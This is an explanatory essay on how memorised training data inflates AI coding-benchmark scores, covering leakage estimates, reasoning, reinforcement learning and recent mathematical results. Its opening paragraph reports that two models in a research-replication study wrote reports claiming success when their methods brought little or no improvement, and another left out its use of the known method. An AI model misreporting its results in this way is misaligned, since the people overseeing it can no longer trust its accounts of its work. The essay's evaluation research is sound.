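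Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to test ideas, but no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older methods to achieve this. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models wrote reports suggesting that they had succeeded.

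While Epoch was finishing the study, the two companies released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its report, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Owen and Bye believe its score came mostly from memory.

As with the coding problems, the models did better when the answer was in their training data. But Astra is also newer and generally stronger than Sol, and a single task can't separate the effect of knowing the answer from that of being a stronger model. Knowing the answer was not enough for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which also seems to have known SDPO but gave up trying to implement it after several failed experiments. Neither of the newer models matched the original paper's result.

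Recall may raise scores less on long tasks than on short ones. A model that remembers the solution to a LeetCode problem has little left to do, but in a project that takes thousands of hours of processor time, even a model that remembers the central idea well still has to make it work.

### What reasoning changes

In the 2023 studies, ChatGPT usually began writing its program almost immediately. Current models first write a long text in which they try out approaches, work through examples and correct errors. In NVIDIA's comparison of training methods, the models averaged between 84,000 and 120,000 tokens per solution on the 2025 olympiad.

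This can shrink the drop without reducing how much a model has memorised. In Zhang and Stadie's formula for leakage, recall adds less to a score when the model can solve more of the problems without it. Suppose a model recalls half of the old solutions. If it can solve 20% of the old problems without recall, recall adds 40 points to its score on them. If reasoning raises that 20% to 90%, recall adds only 5 points, although the model remembers as much as before.

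Allowing many attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model's attempts each succeed 60% of the time on old problems and 10% of the time on new ones. With one attempt, the drop is 50 percentage points. With 50 independent attempts, the model would solve more than 99% of both. The contest results therefore can't show whether the systems would have done better on old problems with a single attempt.

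Reasoning can also make memory more useful, because a model that remembers only the central idea of a solution, or half of it, can test the idea and fill in the rest. A 2023 model with the same fragment might have written a wrong program. If a reasoning model still does worse on newer problems, the gap may therefore come partly from remembered fragments of older solutions rather than whole ones. The written reasoning sometimes shows this, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the Django parameter.

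### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the models practise on problems with automatic tests. In NVIDIA's version, a smaller model wrote sixteen programs for each of 64 problems at a time. Each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the choices that had led to successful programs. If all sixteen programs for a problem passed, or all failed, their rewards were identical and the model could not learn from comparing them.

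If a model finds a working program for an old problem during practice and later reproduces it in a test, that is memorisation, even if nobody posted the program online. Searching the web or the original training text for copies would not reveal this kind of memorisation.

Training on worked solutions can expose a model to old problems far more often than training on web text does. Before the reinforcement learning, Ficek and colleagues trained the same small model on 1.2 million solutions that another model had written for 22,000 contest problems. That is an average of about 55 solutions per problem, and they trained it on each solution three times.

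The model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 70.7% after this stage, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.6%. The researchers had removed the benchmark's problems from the practice material, so practice on those problems can't explain the increase. But the model might do even better on the 22,000 problems it did practise, and a comparison of old and new problems would then partly measure the effect of practice.

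The right cutoff date also becomes less clear. The practice problems may be newer than the web text the model first trained on. If a developer's stated cutoff covers only the web text, some problems from after that date will not be new to the model, and the measured drop will be too small.

### What web search changes

A model that can search the web may find published solutions to problems released after its training cutoff. Suppose its training data end in January 2026 and researchers test it that November on problems from August. If it can search during the test, it may score equally well on old and new problems, even if it remembers none of the solutions and could solve few of the problems alone.

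If models with search switched on still did worse on newer problems, it might only be because older problems have more web pages about them. The relevant date for these models is therefore the day someone first published a solution. Contest organisers and Epoch AI both cut off internet access partly for this reason, although no solution should be online during a live contest anyway.

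## What does the drop say about the ability to generalise?

A model's score on new problems is a better guide than the size of the drop to what it can do without a stored solution. The drop indicates how far the model's score on old problems may overstate its ability, but a model with a large drop can still be better at unfamiliar problems than one with a small drop.

Huang and colleagues tested three models on the easiest band of Codeforces problems.

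| Model | Older problems | Newer problems | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.42% | 11.73% | 69.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 32.74% | 9.03% | 23.71 |
| CodeLlama | 10.30% | 4.52% | 5.78 |

GPT-4's drop is twelve times CodeLlama's, yet GPT-4 solved more than twice as large a share of the newer problems. The comparison is loose, because the dividing date is September 2021 for GPT-4 and March 2023 for the other two models. Still, ranking the three models' ability to generalise by how small their drops are would put them in exactly the wrong order.

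### How much of the older score was recall?

Zhang and Stadie's formula for leakage gives a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT recalled a solution on LeetCode. If it solves a share r of the older problems by recall, and the rest at the same rate, g, as the newer problems, its older score is r + (1 − r) × g. This rearranges to

r = (older score − g) / (1 − g).

With the accepted rates of 68.41% and 20.27%, r is 0.4814 / 0.7973, or about 0.60.

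In other words, out of 100 older problems, ChatGPT would recall solutions to 60. It would have to work on the other 40 and would solve about 8, for a total of 68. Without recall it would have solved about 20. Recall therefore adds 48 problems to the score rather than 60, because ChatGPT would have solved about 12 of the recalled ones anyway.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. One is that, without recall, ChatGPT would solve the older problems at the same rate as the newer ones. If it would instead solve 35% of the older problems without recall, r falls to 0.3341 / 0.65, or about 0.51, and recall adds 33 points instead of 48.

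The formula also treats every recalled solution as correct, although a model may make a mistake when writing out a solution it remembers. The next table shows how much this matters.

| Difficulty | r if recalled solutions always pass | r if they pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.69 |

For easy problems, a small change in the assumption raises the estimate from about four fifths to nearly all. The results for individual languages suggest that the concern is real. For the same problems, the calculation gives r = 0.70 for Java and 0.68 for Python but only 0.38 for C. ChatGPT may have been trained on fewer solutions in C. But Liu and colleagues found that about a fifth of its C programs for older problems did not compile, so it may also have recalled a method and then failed to write it in valid C, which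 the formula counts as no recall.

Finally, the formula assumes that ChatGPT is equally likely to recall problems it could and could not have solved unaided, but this assumption matters less. If it recalled only solutions to problems it could not have solved, r would be 0.48. If it also recalled solutions to every problem it could have solved, r would be 0.68. So if ChatGPT could solve about 20% of the problems unaided and recalled solutions always pass, r is between about a half and two thirds.

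### From copying to inventing

The calculation treats every solution as either recalled or worked out, but many fall in between. It would be more useful to place solutions on a scale from those that depend on one particular document in the training data to those that no document contains.

| Step | Example | What the model must have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | It writes out a published Two Sum program token for token | That program |
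| Renamed copy | It writes the same program with the list called "weights" instead of "nums" | That program |
| Known method in a new setting | It checks a building's entry log for anyone who came in twice within ten minutes, using a lookup table of each person's last entry | How to use lookup tables |
| Combination of known methods | It counts the stretches of a list that add up to a target, using a running total and a lookup table of earlier totals | Each of the two methods |
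| New algorithm | It multiplies matrices in fewer operations than any published method | The subject in general |

In the fourth example, the list 1, 2, 3 with the target 3 has running totals of 0, 1, 3 and 6. A stretch adds up to 3 whenever one total is 3 more than an earlier one. This happens twice, once for the stretch 1, 2 and once for the 3 alone. A programmer who knows running totals and lookup tables but has never seen them used together has to notice that they can be combined.

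A solution's place on the scale depends on the training data as well as the program. Counting such stretches is a common interview exercise, so a model that has seen it may be copying a solution.

There is little evidence that ChatGPT copied solutions literally. If it recalled 60% of the older solutions, about 75 of the 125 programs that Liu and colleagues checked should have been recalled. They found only the six renamed copies. Their check could have missed many others, but it also seems likely that in many of the cases the formula counts as recall, ChatGPT remembered which method solved the problem and wrote a new program. The finding by Roberts and colleagues that GPT-4 did slightly better on widely copied older problems is compatible with either kind of memory.

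On newer problems, ChatGPT could often apply a known method in a new setting. It solved about half of the newer easy problems on LeetCode, most of which need only a simple data structure. It was much worse at combining methods, which medium and hard problems more often require. It solved 14% of the newer medium problems and almost none of the hard ones. In the study by Arefin and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 32% and 7% respectively. Difficulty labels only roughly match the steps of the scale, since an easy problem can depend on an unusual idea and a hard one on a long but standard method. None of these studies tested whether a model could invent a new algorithm, because every contest problem has a solution that its organisers already know.

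GPT-4's errors on Codeforces also suggest that its difficulty was in finding the method. Across all dates, about 70% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test, and other kinds of error changed little over time.

### Does the drop cast doubt on GPT-4's reasoning?

Huang and colleagues write that the drop after September 2021 casts doubt on GPT-4's "actual reasoning abilities". They suspect that the model relied too much on reproducing patterns from training instead of grasping principles it could apply to new problems. They cite other work in which similar models generalised poorly outside their training data, even on simple tasks.

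There is good evidence for this view. In 2023, people pointed to GPT-4's success on contest problems as evidence that it could reason, but most of that success disappeared on new problems. A score of 11.73% on problems rated around 950, the middle of the easiest band, is what the Elo formula predicts for a contestant rated about 600, 200 points below the site's easiest problems.

GPT-4 did solve some problems it had not seen, which a model that could only retrieve solutions would not do. Its results over repeated attempts are stronger evidence of this ability than its single score. When GPT-4 made five attempts at each new problem in the easiest band, it solved 20.09% of them at least once and 9.38% at least three times. If its chance of success had been about 10% per attempt on every problem, it would have solved about 40% at least once and only 1% at least three times. Its successes were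 therefore concentrated on particular problems that it could solve fairly reliably, rather than being lucky guesses spread across the whole set.

Five attempts raised the share of problems solved in the two harder bands to only 3.06% and 0.88%. Some of the new problems that GPT-4 solved reliably may also have closely resembled old ones, although repeats are less likely on Codeforces than on LeetCode.

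After the cutoff, ChatGPT still did far better on easy LeetCode problems than on hard ones, and better on problems that people tended to get right. Retrieval alone would not produce this pattern, since the model had no stored solutions to the new problems. But the pattern doesn't show that the model was reasoning from principles. Easy problems resemble one another more than hard ones do, so a model that adapts the most similar program it remembers would also do best on the easy ones.

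GPT-4's score also depended heavily on difficulty for Codeforces problems from before the cutoff. It fell almost in a straight line as the rating rose (a correlation of −0.97), reaching zero at a rating of 2400. With perfect recall, GPT-4 would have scored the same at every rating, so either it had to work out part of the solution to problems it had seen, or it remembered fewer of the solutions to harder ones.

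People also do better on familiar problems. A contestant who practised a problem last month will probably solve it again but may fail a new one with the same rating, and that gap wouldn't show that the contestant can't reason. A drop in GPT-4's score doesn't by itself show that it can't reason either. The comparison is limited, because GPT-4 had been exposed to far more solutions than any person could study, and few people who solve four fifths of the easy problems they have practised would solve only an eighth of the new ones. But contestants are rated on problems that were new on the day of the contest, so the equivalent measure for GPT-4 is its score on new problems, which was low but above zero.

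The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. On Codeforces, GPT-4 showed very little ability to find a method for a problem unlike any in its training data. GPT-4 and even GPT-3.5 could apply a familiar method to an unfamiliar task, though unreliably, and that counts as reasoning under a broader definition.

### Learning a method from many documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that applying a familiar method differs from retrieving an answer, although both depend on the training data. They used influence functions to estimate which documents affect a model's answers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to trace answers back to scientific papers.

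Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For every question, they ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on the model's response, including any steps it wrote out.

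The results for the two kinds of question were quite different:

- A document that influenced the working for one slope question tended to influence the working for other slope questions with different numbers. The influential documents for one factual question mostly had little to do with those for another.
- The answer to a factual question appeared among its 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.
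- Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

The answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. Ruis and colleagues also tested questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same pattern of shared influence. They conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not looking up answers.

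A model that has learned from thousands of programs how to use a lookup table doesn't need to have seen a problem to solve it. It has learned much as a student learns from worked examples, and this kind of learning belongs at the third step of the scale. A model that recalls one particular LeetCode solution is closer to the factual case, where the answer depends on documents that contain it.

However, the study's questions are much simpler than contest problems, and the researchers chose types that the models could already answer at least 80% of the time. The shared influence also held only within one type of question, so the study provides little evidence about combining methods from different areas. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, and ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model did. The most influential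 documents could therefore be missing, although Ruis and colleagues give several reasons to think this unlikely.

They also say that they are not dismissing contamination. A model can learn a procedure and still retrieve an answer that appeared often enough in training, so it might solve an old LeetCode problem either way.

### A result that no model could have recalled

The models of 2023 could not reach the last step of the scale, but a case from October 2026 shows that models now can. It concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on square tables of numbers that many programs perform constantly.

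The usual method of multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two tables, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the method for each block multiplication reduces the total to about n to the power 2.81. By 2024, researchers had lowered that exponent to about 2.371.

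*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September 2026 and published a proof of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. In November it released a proof that no method can achieve a lower one, along with a version of the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The earlier record was so much higher that the training data could not have contained a proof of 2.25.

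The proof still draws on existing knowledge. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, write that it uses "new ideas" and explain how its parts fit together. Some of those parts are old, including efficient methods for multiplying polynomials and a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s for comparing such problems. One central step computes three polynomial products with one multiplication. It places two polynomials at the low and high ends of a longer one, so that multiplying the longer one by a third polynomial gives both products at once. It then fits another, rearranged product into the space between them.

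OpenAI's proof shows that faster methods exist but doesn't give one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) generalises the three-for-one step and uses it to construct an explicit algorithm. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only on impossibly large tables, so it has no practical use in software.

The case is strong evidence that an AI system can do more than recall stored solutions and solve standard exercises. It can't show that GPT-4 had the same ability in 2023, since the systems are more than three years apart. It also doesn't show how often a current system solves an ordinary new task.

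The success rate across a larger set of problems is more informative. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad release of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

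A success rate of 6% or 9% is extraordinary on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it is little evidence of how well a model handles routine programming, where the tasks are far easier and even a 10% failure rate would be a nuisance. Failed attempts also matter less when the goal is a discovery. A system that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts, and a formal proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer who asks a model to change a payroll system usually wants the first version to work, and may have only a few tests to check it.
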